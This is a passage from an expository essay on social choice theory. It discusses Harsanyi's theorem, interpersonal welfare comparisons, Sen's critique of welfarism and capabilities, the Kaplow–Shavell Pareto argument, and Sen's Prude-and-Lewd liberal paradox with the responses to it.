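Suppose that everyone's utility for gambles is the square root of their welfare, and that x and y give two people welfare of (9, 1) and (4, 4). With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 3 + 1 for x and 2 + 2 for y, which makes them equally good. A utilitarian who adds up welfare would choose x, because its total is 10 and y's is 8. The theorem is correct, but the quantity it adds up may not be the one that utilitarians care about. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that we have no better way to measure gaps in welfare than by the risks people take to close them, but this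 assumes that attitudes to risk reflect nothing else.

### How comparisons can be known or agreed

All of these rules assume that somebody can compare different people's welfare. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that such comparisons are meaningless, but it doesn't settle a disagreement about a particular case. Economists have tried to infer people's relative welfare from their spending, questionnaire answers and living conditions. Sen admits that it is easy to find flaws in each method.

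Roberts describes one such method. We choose a standard situation, such as good health, and ask what income would make each person as well off in that situation as they are now. If somebody with asthma and an income of £30,000 would be equally well off with good health and £22,000, we record £22,000. Each person's own preferences determine their figure, and we can then apply any rule to the figures. But we have assumed that two people with the same figure are equally well off, and someone who thinks that some people benefit more from a pound than others would reject this.

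Another approach is to ask people to make the comparisons. Greaves and Lederman begin with the claim that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. Philosophers who hold that a person's well-being consists in getting what they prefer need to explain what makes this true, since the queen's preferences and the slave's are each about their own lives. One proposal appeals to "extended preferences", such as a preference for being Victoria in her circumstances over being the slave in his.

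If everybody had the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi believed, we could use them to compare people's welfare. But people may disagree about whether a life of achievement is better than a life of pleasure, and then we have to combine many rankings into one, which is Arrow's problem again.

The simplest solution is to count one life as at least as good as another only if everybody ranks them that way. A single person who thinks education is a misfortune then prevents us from concluding that an educated life is better than an otherwise equal life without it. Greaves and Lederman prove that this weakness is hard to avoid. Suppose a rule for combining extended preferences satisfies weak Pareto and independence, treats everyone alike, and has transitive strict comparisons. If people's preferences are varied enough, the rule gives each of them a veto, even if we allow it to leave some lives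 unranked. Greaves and Lederman recommend that supporters of extended preferences give up independence, although they think other objections to the approach are fatal.

Their result also matters for Sen's partial comparability, which he says often rests on what different points of view have in common. If every point of view counts, a single person who thinks that Nero's pleasure outweighed everything else can block the verdict about Rome. Sen's method therefore needs a way to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to count. This is much harder if comparisons are only value judgments than if they are at least partly factual, because we could then dismiss some opinions as mistaken.

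### What levels and gains still leave out

Roberts argues that even when levels and gains are comparable, a rule can't respond to much of what people care about in a distribution. Adding the same constant to everybody's utility changes no comparison of levels or gains. A rule must therefore treat a society in abject poverty exactly as it treats one with unlimited riches, provided the gaps in utility between people are the same.

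We may also stretch or shrink all the gaps together, so a rule cannot give inequality more weight as it grows. In Roberts's example, society considers (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good. If we halve every distance from 10, the second option becomes (9, 12), and if we double every distance, it becomes (6, 18). Society must consider all four equally good. The rule that counts the worse-off person twice, for example, gives each a score of 30. Many people would accept the small sacrifice in (9, 12) and refuse the large one in (6, 18), but no rule that uses only levels and gains can rank the options that way.

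To do better, we need numbers with more meaning. Blackorby and Bossert describe two possibilities.

- If the size of a gap has a meaning of its own, we may add a constant to everybody's utility but not stretch the scale. This permits the Kolm-Pollak rules, which rank lists by the total of −e^(−γu) over all individual utilities u, where γ is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favours equality. With γ at about 0.24, (10, 10) is level with (8, 14), worse than (9, 12) and better than (6, 18).
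- If zero has a meaning and is the same for everybody, we may stretch the scale but not add to it. A rule can then count utilities below zero twice. It gives (−2, 5) a score of 1 and (1, 1) a score of 2, so it prefers the second, although the first has the higher sum.

How serious the criticism is depends on why the numbers lack this meaning. Roberts distinguishes information that makes no sense from information we merely don't have. If "three times as well off" makes no sense, we can't use these rules. If it makes sense and we only lack the data, we can estimate it roughly from income, health and other evidence.

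Roberts finds a similar limit on combining utility with other considerations, such as freedom from coercion, even if we drop the Pareto condition. Take a society of one person who has more utility under x but more freedom under y. We might want a large gain in utility, but not a small one, to outweigh the loss of freedom. But with only two options to compare, a change of scale turns a gain of 1 into a gain of 100. So the rule must always follow the person's utility or never follow it.

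With more people, and when both levels and gains of utility can be compared between them, facts about freedom can affect how much weight each person's utility gets, but they can't be traded off against utility as a separate good. If only levels can be compared, a rule could use the worst-off person's utility to evaluate coercive societies and the median person's to evaluate free ones. That rule favours freedom only where utilities are unequal, because when everyone is equally well off, the median and worst-off people have the same utility.

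## What welfarism leaves out

Ranking societies by total utility and ranking them by the utility of their worst-off member lead to different verdicts about distribution, but both rankings depend only on how well off people are. Sen named this restriction welfarism. His 1979 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires judgments of social states to be "based exclusively on, and taken as an increasing function of" the individual utilities in those states.

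- Welfarism is the view that we should judge social states only by the individual utilities in them. Notation: there is a single ordering R* of lists of utilities such that, for all x and y, x R y exactly when (U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)) R* (U₁(y), …, Uₙ(y)).

Utilitarianism is the best-known kind of welfarism, but a welfarist may also favour equality of utilities. Welfarists may value liberty, health or clean air, but only for what these add to people's utilities. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin calls welfarism a "reductionist model of distributive justice" in which each person is a machine that produces utility.

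### How three conditions lead to welfarism

A rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, independence and Pareto indifference must be welfarist, even if nobody chose welfarism. Together, these conditions imply neutrality, which here means that society must rank two pairs of alternatives the same way if the utilities in the two pairs are the same.

Suppose x and y are tax plans, while z and w are prison plans. Under one list of utility functions, x gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and y gives them 4 each. Under a different list, z gives them 9 and 1, and w gives them 4 each. We can show that society must rank z against w exactly as it ranks x against y.

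1. By unrestricted domain, the rule must also produce an ordering for a third list, in which x and z both give (9, 1) while y and w both give (4, 4).
2. In the third list, each person is as well off under x as under z, so Pareto indifference puts x level with z. For the same reason, it puts y level with w.
3. If society puts x above y in the third list, transitivity requires it to put z above w. The same goes for a tie or the opposite ranking.
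4. The utilities under x and y are the same in the first list as in the third, so by independence society ranks x and y the same way in both. Likewise, it ranks z and w the same way in the second list as in the third.

If the two pairs share an alternative, we can reach the same result in several steps through another alternative. The rule can now use only the numbers, whatever the plans do to taxpayers or prisoners.

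Pareto indifference is the condition to question, because it already assumes welfarism for one special case. It implies that two states are equally good whenever each person is as well off in one as in the other, however much their tax plans or prisons differ. The other two conditions extend that assumption to every comparison. Someone who thinks that two states can differ in value even when everyone's utility is the same in both should therefore reject step 2.

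The proof by decisive groups showed that Arrow's own conditions also lead to neutrality, at least for strict preferences. In his Nobel lecture, Sen calls "neutrality" a flattering name for "only an informational restriction" and explains why it matters for distribution. The ban on comparing people already prevents a rule from responding to unequal utilities. Neutrality also prevents it from responding to unequal incomes, even though incomes are part of the description of a social state.

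### Peter and Paul

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how neutrality differs from independence. Peter is very rich and Paul is very poor, and we are considering whether to move a little of Peter's money to Paul. Paul prefers the transfer and Peter prefers the status quo. Now suppose Paul is rich and Peter is poor, and we are again considering a transfer from Peter to Paul. Their preferences are unchanged, though Paul now wants the money for another Bugatti.

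The pattern of preferences is the same in both cases. A neutral rule that uses only these preferences must therefore approve both transfers, reject both or treat both as ties. In 1977, Paul Samuelson wrote of a similar case involving chocolate that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

Independence does not have this consequence, because it doesn't tie society's ranking of the first transfer to its ranking of the second. For example, a rule that ignores preferences and ranks states by how equal incomes are approves the first transfer and rejects the second, and it meets all of Arrow's conditions except weak Pareto.

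The example is a good objection to neutrality when a rule uses only people's rankings. It is a weaker objection to welfarism, because a welfarist who can compare people's utilities can easily answer it. If the poor man has the lower utility in each case, a small transfer to him counts as an improvement under the worst-off rule, and a transfer away from him does not. To test welfarism itself, we need two states that give each person the same utility but differ in some other way.

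### Torture and redistribution

Sen gave such an example, with two people and three states, in *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements* (1979). The numbers below are illustrative and fit Chang's description of the example in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000).

| State | What happens | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | Person 1 is poor and person 2 is rich | 4 | 10 |
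| y | The government moves some of person 2's wealth to person 1 | 7 | 8 |
| z | The government lets person 1 torture person 2, which person 1 enjoys | 7 | 8 |

Any welfarist rule ranks y and z as equally good. Anyone who supports the redistribution because it raises total utility from 14 to 15, or the lowest utility from 4 to 7, must also consider the torture an improvement on x. Sen objects that a person's enjoyment of food, shelter or liberty should not have to carry the same weight as his enjoyment of torturing somebody.

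The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare called examples of this kind fantasies. He argued that our moral intuitions developed for ordinary life, where sadists do not gain more than their victims lose, so we should not trust those intuitions in cases that never arise. Chang answers that the gains need not be fantastically intense if enough people gain. If a victim loses 1,000 units of utility and each persecutor gains one, 1,001 persecutors are enough for the persecution to raise the total. This answer works against a rule that adds up utilities, but not against the worst-off rule, under which the number of persecutors makes no difference.

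Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, defended the view by treating the prohibition of torture as a principle derived from a concern for welfare. On this account, we condemn torture because it nearly always does more harm than good, and we keep condemning it out of habit when somebody stipulates that it doesn't. This explains why welfarists and their critics agree about almost every real case of torture. But Ng's defence still implies that y and z would be equally good if everyone's welfare were the same in both, which Sen denies. The two sides disagree about a basic value, so neither can prove the other wrong by pointing to further consequences.

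A more tempting reply is to leave sadistic pleasures out of the calculation. Chang favours something like this, and would also exclude the satisfaction of racist preferences. But to exclude a pleasure on these grounds we have to know where it came from, and welfarism does not allow us to use that information. Sen makes this point in *Equality of What?* (1979) when discussing John Rawls's argument that pleasure in other people's deprivation is wrong in itself. According to Sen, we can reject welfarism without going as far as Rawls. Someone who thinks that such a pleasure has some value, but less than an equally intense pleasure in eating or working, has already rejected it.

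Some moral claims are not about anybody's pleasure or well-being. A woman who earns less than men in the same job can demand equal pay because she does the same work. She does not have to show that she is less happy than the men or that her poverty is worse than theirs. Sen observes that such claims have been important in social movements, and he finds it hard to believe that they are all indirect ways of asking for more welfare.

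### People who have learned to want little

In the torture example, Sen accepts utilities as a correct measure of how well each person is doing, but he also argues that they can be inaccurate. People who have been deprived for a long time may come to terms with their deprivation, take pleasure in small things and stop wanting what they cannot have. Their utility then rises, whether defined as pleasure or as the satisfaction of desires, but they are as deprived as before.

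The philosopher Jon Elster named this kind of adjustment after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. *Pigou’s “Old” Welfare Economics, Hicks’s Farewell to Welfarism* uses Elster's sour grapes as one of three parables against welfarism. It also recounts that the economist John Hicks, a founder of the new welfare economics, abandoned welfarism in the late 1950s.

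The evidence in Sen's Nobel lecture comes from people's reports of their own health. In a survey of Bengal in 1944, the year after a great famine began there, hardly any widows described themselves as being in "indifferent health", while large numbers of widowers complained of it. Sen also found that people in the Indian states with the worst schools and medical care typically report the least illness, while people in Kerala, which has some of the best, report the most.

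These figures show that we cannot use people's own reports to find out who is ill, but they are less conclusive about adaptation. People in Kerala may report more illness because they see doctors more often and learn what is wrong with them, without being any less content. The widows may have felt ill but thought they were not supposed to complain. Sen recommends looking at undernutrition, diagnosed disease, illiteracy and death rates as well as at what people say, and his recommendation holds on any of these explanations.

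A welfarist could try to correct for adaptation by using the desires people would have if they had grown up with better opportunities. But to know whose desires need correcting, we have to find out who has been deprived, and we can't find that out from the desires themselves. The correction therefore depends on the kind of facts Sen wants to use directly.

The opposite danger is that an official may dismiss what poor people say they want as a symptom of their poverty. Sen's position does not require dismissing those wants. In *Equality of What?* he describes welfarism as an extreme view that one can reject while still counting pleasure and desire, as long as one also considers, for example, whether a person is hungry, cold or oppressed.

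### From primary goods to capabilities

If utility is an unreliable measure, we have to decide what else to compare. In his Nobel lecture, Sen phrases this question as "interpersonal comparison of what?" The rules from the previous section do not answer it, because they work with any numbers that we can compare between people. We could apply the worst-off rule to incomes or years of healthy life as easily as to utilities.

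Rawls proposed "primary goods", which are things any rational person would want whatever else they want. They include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. His theory first secures equal basic liberties, then gives priority to those who have the fewest of these goods. This avoids an awkward result of giving priority to those with the least utility, which would give extra income to somebody who needs champagne and caviar to be as happy as others are with a sandwich and beer. Rawls holds people responsible for their own aims, so expensive tastes give nobody a claim to more.

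Sen objects that the same reasoning ignores disability. Suppose we divide £100 between Ann, who can't walk, and Bob, who can. Bob's utility is twice the square root of his income. In one case, Ann gets half as much utility from any income as Bob would. In the other, she is so cheerful that she gets just as much.

| What we try to do | Ann's share if she gets half as much utility | Ann's share if she is cheerful |
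| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise total utility | £20 | £50 |
| Raise the lowest utility | £80 | £50 |
| Equalise income, a primary good | £50 | £50 |

The worst-off rule gives Ann extra money for her disability, whereas maximising the total gives her less because of it. But the extra money stops once she learns to be cheerful. Equal incomes make no allowance for her disability in either case. In the right-hand column, all three approaches give her £50, although she still can't walk and may need much of her money for a wheelchair and taxis. Combining the three approaches wouldn't help, because none of them uses the information that she can't get around.

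Rawls defended setting aside hard cases such as disability because they can "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replies that leaving out disability for fear of making a mistake guarantees the opposite mistake. He adds that the problem extends beyond a few hard cases. People's needs vary with their health, climate, working conditions and even body size, so the same goods do different things for different people. He calls it a kind of "fetishism" to treat goods themselves as the advantage people get from them.

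Sen's alternative is to compare capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. Examples include being able to move about, eat enough and take part in the life of a community. Capabilities depend both on goods and on how well a person can turn goods into a way of living. In his Nobel lecture, Sen gives the example of someone whose income is well above the poverty line but who needs kidney dialysis. After paying for treatment, this person may be unable to live a minimally decent life.

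The same income can also buy less in a place that often floods, or in a district with high crime or infectious disease. In a rich society, a person may need more money to take part in ordinary social life, because the customs there are more expensive. Sen credits Adam Smith with this last observation.

Capabilities differ from achievements. Someone who is fasting and someone who has no food may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten. Sen thinks this freedom matters for responsible adults, who may have good reasons not to use every opportunity. Capabilities are also harder to measure than achievements, since we can observe what people eat more easily than what they could have eaten.

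Sen thinks it is more useful to study incomes than capabilities when explaining a famine. Famine struck Bengal in 1943, Ethiopia in 1973 and Bangladesh in 1974 although food production had fallen little or not at all. People can starve when their wages collapse or prices rise, even if there is enough food in the country.

### Weights and incomplete rankings

A person has many capabilities, and comparing people or policies requires judging how much each capability matters. Suppose three policies have these effects on a community, each scored from 0 to 10.

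| Policy | Health | Schooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 8 | 4 |
| y | 5 | 6 |
| z | 4 | 3 |

If health and schooling count equally, x has the higher average, at 6 against 5.5 for y. If schooling counts for two-thirds of the total, y has the higher average, at about 5.7 against 5.3 for x. The two policies score the same when health counts for 40 per cent. We can't determine the right weights from the figures, and people who value health and schooling differently will disagree.

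Sen accepts that the resulting comparisons may be only partial, and that they often rest on what different points of view have in common. If the reasonable weights for health range from 30 to 70 per cent, x ranks higher at some weights and y at others, so we leave those two unranked. But both are better than z at any weights, because each is better for health and for schooling. We can therefore reject z without deciding between x and y. If discussion narrows the range to 50 to 70 per cent, x also ranks above y.

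This is the method Sen used for Nero and the Romans, with weights on capabilities in place of conversions between people's utilities. Reporting the resulting incomplete ranking is more honest than reporting an exact index whose weights nobody can defend, but the ranking is less useful to a minister who can fund only one of x and y and has to choose today.

The range of reasonable weights is as open to dispute as the range of conversions was, because one person who cares only about schooling can stop us from ranking x above y unless somebody rules that view out. Capabilities better describe how people are doing than utilities do, at least for people who have adapted to deprivation, but we still have to aggregate. Some critics also charge that judging people by their capabilities subordinates the person.

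### A wider catalogue of excluded information

Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, treats welfarism as one of several ways a rule can exclude information. He describes each as a "data filter" that takes everything we could know about a society and two of its options, and keeps only what counts as relevant to ranking them. If the filter keeps the same information in two cases, the rule must give the same result in both.

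| Information a rule may exclude | Example of a fact it then can't use |
| --- | --- |
| Comparisons of utility | Ann is worse off than Bob |
| Utilities under other options | Ann would gain far more from a third policy |
| Features of the options other than utility | One policy permits torture |
| Traits for which people are responsible | Bob is unhappy because he has expensive tastes |
| The situation of people whom the choice doesn't affect | Everybody else is much richer than Ann and Bob |
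| Limits on what is feasible | Society can't afford the third policy |

Excluding a fact as irrelevant is different from excluding it because we don't know it. Fleurbaey imagines a utilitarian planner who has data on people's levels of utility but not on their gains. She could apply the worst-off rule with those data, but that gives her no reason to adopt it. If she believes that total utility is what matters, she should try to get better data.

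He finds a better reason for ignoring utilities in Rawls and Ronald Dworkin's argument that people are responsible for their own satisfaction. On this view, society should respect people's preferences but treat their happiness as a private matter, so Ann's cheerfulness wouldn't count against her. This doesn't fully deal with adaptation, because a woman who has learned not to want an education will also rank it low in her preferences, and we can hardly hold her responsible for that.

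Fleurbaey restates Arrow's impossibility as a conflict among three conditions. No reasonable rule can hold people responsible for their utility functions, ignore utilities under infeasible options, and ignore which options are feasible, all at once. Sen and most other social choice theorists avoid the impossibility by giving up the first condition and comparing people's well-being. Fleurbaey argues that we can keep the first condition and give up one of the others. His rule for Ann and Bob's apples and oranges does this by using their preferences over baskets that nobody had proposed to give them.

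### Whether fairness must make everyone worse off

The strongest argument for welfarism comes from the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they claim that anyone who gives weight to something besides utility must sometimes prefer a policy that is worse for everybody. In a 2004 reply under the same title, they restate their assumptions that the method assigns a number to every complete description of the world, and that this number varies continuously with the amount of a single good, so a tiny change in that amount can't make the number jump.

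Sen's example illustrates the argument. Suppose that a non-welfarist gives redistribution, y, a score of 10 and torture, z, a score of 4, although each person has the same utility in both states. Now suppose that z also gives each person a small sum of money, and that both want more money. Both people, including the torture victim, now prefer z to y, because each was as well off in z as in y before the money was added. But if the sum is small enough, continuity keeps the score of z close to 4, so the non-welfarist still ranks y higher.

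The same steps work for any non-welfarist method that meets the assumptions. Such a method must rank some pair of states differently even though each person's utility is the same in both. If everyone in the lower-ranked state receives a small enough gift, the method still ranks that state lower, even though everyone is now better off in it. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that we should give up notions of fairness as independent standards for judging policy. They argue that it is hard to see whom a principle of fairness protects when following it harms every person it could be meant to help.

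Chang replies that a theory of fairness can include the Pareto principle and give it priority. Fairness would then matter only when people's preferences conflict, and would help decide whose interests should prevail. In the example, such a theory ranks y above z when the utilities are equal, but accepts the new version of z once both people prefer it. The victim has a right not to be tortured, but he can waive that right to keep his wealth.

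This avoids making everybody worse off, but it requires giving up continuity, since an extra penny for each person can move torture from below redistribution to above it in the ranking. The priority can also create cycles. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, people disagree about how c compares with each of them, and fairness favours b over c and c over a. Following unanimous preferences where they exist and fairness elsewhere then ranks a over b, b over c, and c over a. Chang constructs social welfare functions that avoid cycles and rank every pair of options, and he argues that the conditions they violate are too restrictive.

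Attacking continuity may not be enough to defeat the argument. Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, agrees that the original assumption is problematic but proves a similar result from a weaker one, proximity preservation. Woo defends it as a safeguard against magnifying small errors. If we can't measure people's incomes to the nearest penny, we have reason to distrust a method in which a one-penny difference can change whether torture is judged acceptable.

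A critic of welfarism can instead accept the conclusion. Anyone who cares about something besides utility is willing to give up at least a little utility for it, and the theorem shows that this sometimes means a little of everybody's. It does not show that such cases are common or that the loss must be large. Someone who would give up a penny of everyone's income to prevent torture is being consistent, and may reasonably think the loss is worth it.

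He can also question what "worse off" means. Kaplow and Shavell count people as worse off when their utility is lower. If people have adapted to deprivation, a reform might give all of them schooling and medical care that they don't yet want, which would go against all their preferences but expand what each of them can do. Sen can deny that this reform makes everybody worse off. He can't say the same about the torture example, where deprivation hasn't shaped anyone's preferences. There he has to hold that a unanimous preference is sometimes not a good enough reason, and he had already argued in 1970 that respect for individual liberty leads to the same conclusion.

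## Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that a rule that always follows unanimous preferences can't also guarantee each of two people control over one private matter. The matters can be as small as whether someone sleeps on his back or his side, or what colour he paints his bathroom.

The theorem uses two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and weak Pareto, and adds one of Sen's own.

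- Minimal liberty (Sen first called it minimal liberalism): at least two people are each decisive, in both directions, over at least one pair of alternatives. Notation: there are two people i and j and two pairs {x, y} and {z, w} such that, for every profile, x Pᵢ y implies x P y and y Pᵢ x implies y P x, and likewise for j over z and w.

Any rule that satisfies all three conditions produces a cycle of strict social preferences at some profile. Sen had in mind pairs that differ only in some detail of the person's own life, but the proof doesn't require that restriction.

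### The prude, the lewd and one book

In Sen's example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Either Prude reads it (a), Lewd reads it (b), or nobody does (c).

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | c, nobody reads | a, Prude reads | b, Lewd reads |
| Lewd | a, Prude reads | b, Lewd reads | c, nobody reads |

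Prude thinks the book is indecent, but he would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would get even more pleasure from making Prude read it.

1. Options a and c differ only in whether Prude reads the book. He prefers c, so by minimal liberty society puts c above a.
2. Options b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads it. He prefers b, so society puts b above c.
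3. Both prefer a to b, so by weak Pareto society puts a above b.

The social ranking now places a above b, b above c, and c above a. If Prude has to read the book, society overrules his preference about his own reading, and if nobody reads it, society overrules Lewd's preference about his. If Lewd reads it, both of them would have preferred that Prude read it instead.

### Why the ways out of Arrow's theorem don't help

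Sen's proof uses only one profile. Independence links what a rule does at different profiles, so the proof doesn't need it, and dropping it doesn't avoid the paradox. Points voting, for example, escapes Arrow's theorem by violating independence. With two points for first place and one for second, a gets three points, c gets two and b gets one. The ranking is consistent, but it overrules Prude on a and c and Lewd on b and c.

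Giving up full transitivity doesn't help either, because the three social preferences are all strict and form a cycle. The rule that gives everybody a veto avoids cycles, but it ranks c and a equally because Lewd prefers a, so Prude doesn't get to decide his own reading. Measuring and comparing utilities also doesn't help, because weak Pareto and minimal liberty apply whatever the numbers are and still produce the same cycle.

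The paradox also arises when the two people's pairs have no option in common. Suppose person 1 decides between x and y, and person 2 decides between z and w. From best to worst, person 1 ranks the options w, x, y, z, and person 2 ranks them y, z, w, x. Society must then rank x above y because person 1 does, z above w because person 2 does, and y above z and w above x because both do. These four rankings form a cycle. The same result holds in a larger society if everyone else also prefers y to z and w to x.

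The proof still works with a condition weaker than minimal liberty. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of course slides with the same title as Sen's article, gives a version in which each person's preference is decisive in only one direction. In the example, it is enough that Prude has a right not to read the book and Lewd has a right to read it.

According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can arise even if a theory of rights allows for people who understand the same events differently, as Prude and Lewd surely do. Some had hoped that such a theory would ease the conflict.

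### Unanimity for the wrong reasons

Prude and Lewd both prefer a to b, but neither does so because of his own reading. Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd, and Lewd wants to see Prude squirm. These preferences are meddlesome, meaning that they oppose what somebody else wants for his own life. They are also strong. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it, so he cares more about Lewd's reading than about his own. Lewd would rather read the book himself than have nobody read it, but he would most like Prude to read it, so he cares more about Prude's reading than about his own.

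Suppose instead that Prude is secretly curious about the book and Lewd has grown bored with it. Both still prefer a to b, but now because of what each wants to read himself. Weak Pareto requires the same verdict in both cases because it excludes information about people's reasons. Chang quotes Sen, who calls the condition a "weak form of welfarism" because it makes all other information unnecessary when everyone's utility rankings agree.

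Sen concluded in 1976 that the paradox shows "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule". He conceded that there is something very central in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer, but he objected to treating a unanimous preference as sufficient without asking what it is based on. When everybody wants the same thing, that is usually an excellent reason to choose it, but in the book example the shared preference comes from two people's wishes to run each other's lives.

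### Rights as limits on what society ranks

Hardly anyone disputes the proof, so critics have mostly attacked the minimal liberty condition. Hillinger and Lapham denied in 1971 that it describes liberalism correctly. In his reply that year, Sen said he had feared "definitional disputes" when he wrote the article.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gave this kind of objection more substance by arguing that rights don't determine a ranking of alternatives. People exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes some features of the world, and society's ranking is used only to choose among the remaining possibilities. Once Prude declines the book and Lewd takes it, society has nothing left to decide. It doesn't have to rank a, b and c, so no cycle arises.

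Nozick's account is much closer to how a liberal society works, where Lewd doesn't need a committee's permission to read a novel. But it avoids the cycle by not applying weak Pareto to a and b, so the two men get b even though both prefer a. Anyone who accepts his account therefore agrees with Sen that a unanimous preference doesn't always settle what should happen.

They still disagree about how liberty matters. Sen thinks that violating someone's liberty makes a state of affairs worse, so others have a reason to prevent the violation. But if rights only limit what each person may do, a passer-by who sees Lewd's neighbours burning his book has done his duty as long as he doesn't join in.

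### Rights as permitted moves

Suzumura traces a series of game-theoretic accounts of rights to Nozick's remarks. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura propose one of them in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992).

- A game form is a list of the moves open to each person, together with the outcome of every combination of moves. It doesn't include anybody's preferences. On this account, people exercise their rights by choosing freely among their permitted moves, even if they dislike the outcome.

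Gaertner and colleagues argue that Sen's condition often conflicts with our ordinary idea of a right. A kind of case that Gibbard introduced in 1974 illustrates the conflict. Ann and Bob each put on a white or blue shirt. Ann wants their shirts to match, and Bob wants them to differ. Suppose each is decisive between any two outcomes that differ only in his or her own shirt.

| Outcomes compared | Who decides | Which one society prefers |
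| --- | --- | --- |
| Both white, or Ann blue and Bob white | Ann | Both white |
| Ann blue and Bob white, or both blue | Bob | Ann blue and Bob white |
| Both blue, or Ann white and Bob blue | Ann | Both blue |
| Ann white and Bob blue, or both white | Bob | Ann white and Bob blue |

This cycle arises without using weak Pareto. Whatever Ann and Bob wear, one of them would rather have worn the other colour, so if liberty means being decisive over all these pairs, someone's liberty is always violated. But each of them got dressed at home without interference. In a game form, each has two permitted moves, and their rights don't conflict.

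I think this is a convincing objection to defining liberty as getting the outcome one prefers, at least when people's choices interact.

It doesn't remove the conflict with weak Pareto, which remains even if Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes that their choices aren't independent in Sen's version, because at most one of them can read the only copy. With two copies, their choices are independent. Suppose each man gets one point if he gets his way about his own reading and two points if he gets his way about the other man's.

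| Who reads | Prude's points | Lewd's points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 3 | 0 |
| Only Prude | 2 | 2 |
| Only Lewd | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

Prude gains a point by not reading and Lewd gains a point by reading, whatever the other does. If both act on this, only Lewd reads, and each gets one point when he could have had two. Ben Fine observed in 1975 that Sen's example has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each choose what is best for themselves both end up worse off than they could have been. *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) works out when rights in a game form conflict with the Pareto criterion in this way.

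With a single copy, the result depends on who gets the first chance to take it. If Prude chooses first, he voluntarily reads the book because he knows that Lewd otherwise will. If Lewd chooses first, he reads it because Prude would otherwise leave it unread. Both procedures let each man refuse the book, but only the first leads to Prude reading it, which both men prefer to Lewd reading it.

Sen replied in 1992 that somebody still has to decide which moves to permit. To decide whether people may smoke on a train, for example, we have to consider what happens to the other passengers. Game forms describe the exercise of a right better than Sen's condition does, but we can't choose a good game form without judging its outcomes.

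### Waiving and trading rights

Gibbard's own solution keeps Sen's framework but lets people waive their rights. Roughly, a person waives his right to x over y if other people's rights, or unanimous preferences, would lead from x to something he likes no better than y. Prude has a right to c over a, but if he uses it, Lewd's right leads from c to b, which Prude likes less than a, so he waives it. Lewd keeps his right to b over c because the unanimous preference for a over b leads from b to a, his favourite. Society then ranks a first, b second and c last, without a cycle. Gibbard proved that rights of this weaker kind are always compatible with weak Pareto.

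The problem is that the rule infers Prude's waiver from his ranking without asking him. He may think he is entitled to refuse the book whatever Lewd does next. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* finds neither Gibbard's proposal nor a similar one by Julian Blau completely satisfactory. It offers other ways to weaken rights but acknowledges that these also have deficiencies.

A contract would supply the missing consent. Prude promises to read the book, Lewd promises not to, and both get an outcome they prefer to b. Chang defends this kind of solution and argues that alienable rights follow from familiar liberal principles. If Prude is free to refuse the book, he should also be free to agree to read it.

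But the contract isn't stable. Once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, since he prefers c to a. If there were two copies, Lewd would also gain by secretly reading his own. According to Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Prude agrees to read only if Lewd doesn't, so he has a reason to want Lewd watched. Sen objected that enforcing such a contract would itself threaten liberty, because somebody would have to check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages.

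This objection depends on the example. In another of Gibbard's cases, Alice wants a blue house and her neighbour Bob wants a green one, but they hate each other. Each would accept a house in a colour they dislike, red for Alice and yellow for Bob, if the other had to do the same. They could sign a contract to paint the houses red and yellow, and anyone could check from the street whether they had kept it.

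Sen's other answer applies to both cases. Even if a contract would give both people something they prefer, they may not want to sign it. Prude can dislike the thought of Lewd reading the book and still believe that what Lewd reads is none of his business. If two people do sign freely, a liberal has little to object to, because their agreement justifies the outcome. But a planner who knows only their rankings can't assume that they would have agreed.

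### Leaving out preferences about other people

In 1976 Sen proposed that people could choose which of their preferences should count. If Prude asks society not to count his preference for a over b, because it concerns Lewd's reading, the preference for a over b is no longer unanimous. Society can then rank b above c and c above a. One tolerant person is enough to break this cycle. This fits Sen's suggestion in the original article that liberty may ultimately depend on people respecting each other's personal choices.

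We could go further and assume that nobody has meddlesome preferences. Blau proved in 1975 that the paradox can't arise without them. But then each person's liberty depends on other people's attitudes. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* shows that a version of the paradox also affects Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and gives reasons to doubt that restricting preferences is an easy way out. On Pettit's account, someone is free only if nobody has arbitrary power over him, so Lewd would not be free merely because his neighbours happened to be tolerant.

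The alternative is to allow all preferences and have the rule ignore the parts that concern other people. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives an exact version of this approach for choices between gambles, the setting of Harsanyi's theorem. In this version, each person's utility is the sum of a part that depends on their own outcome and a part that depends on everyone else's.

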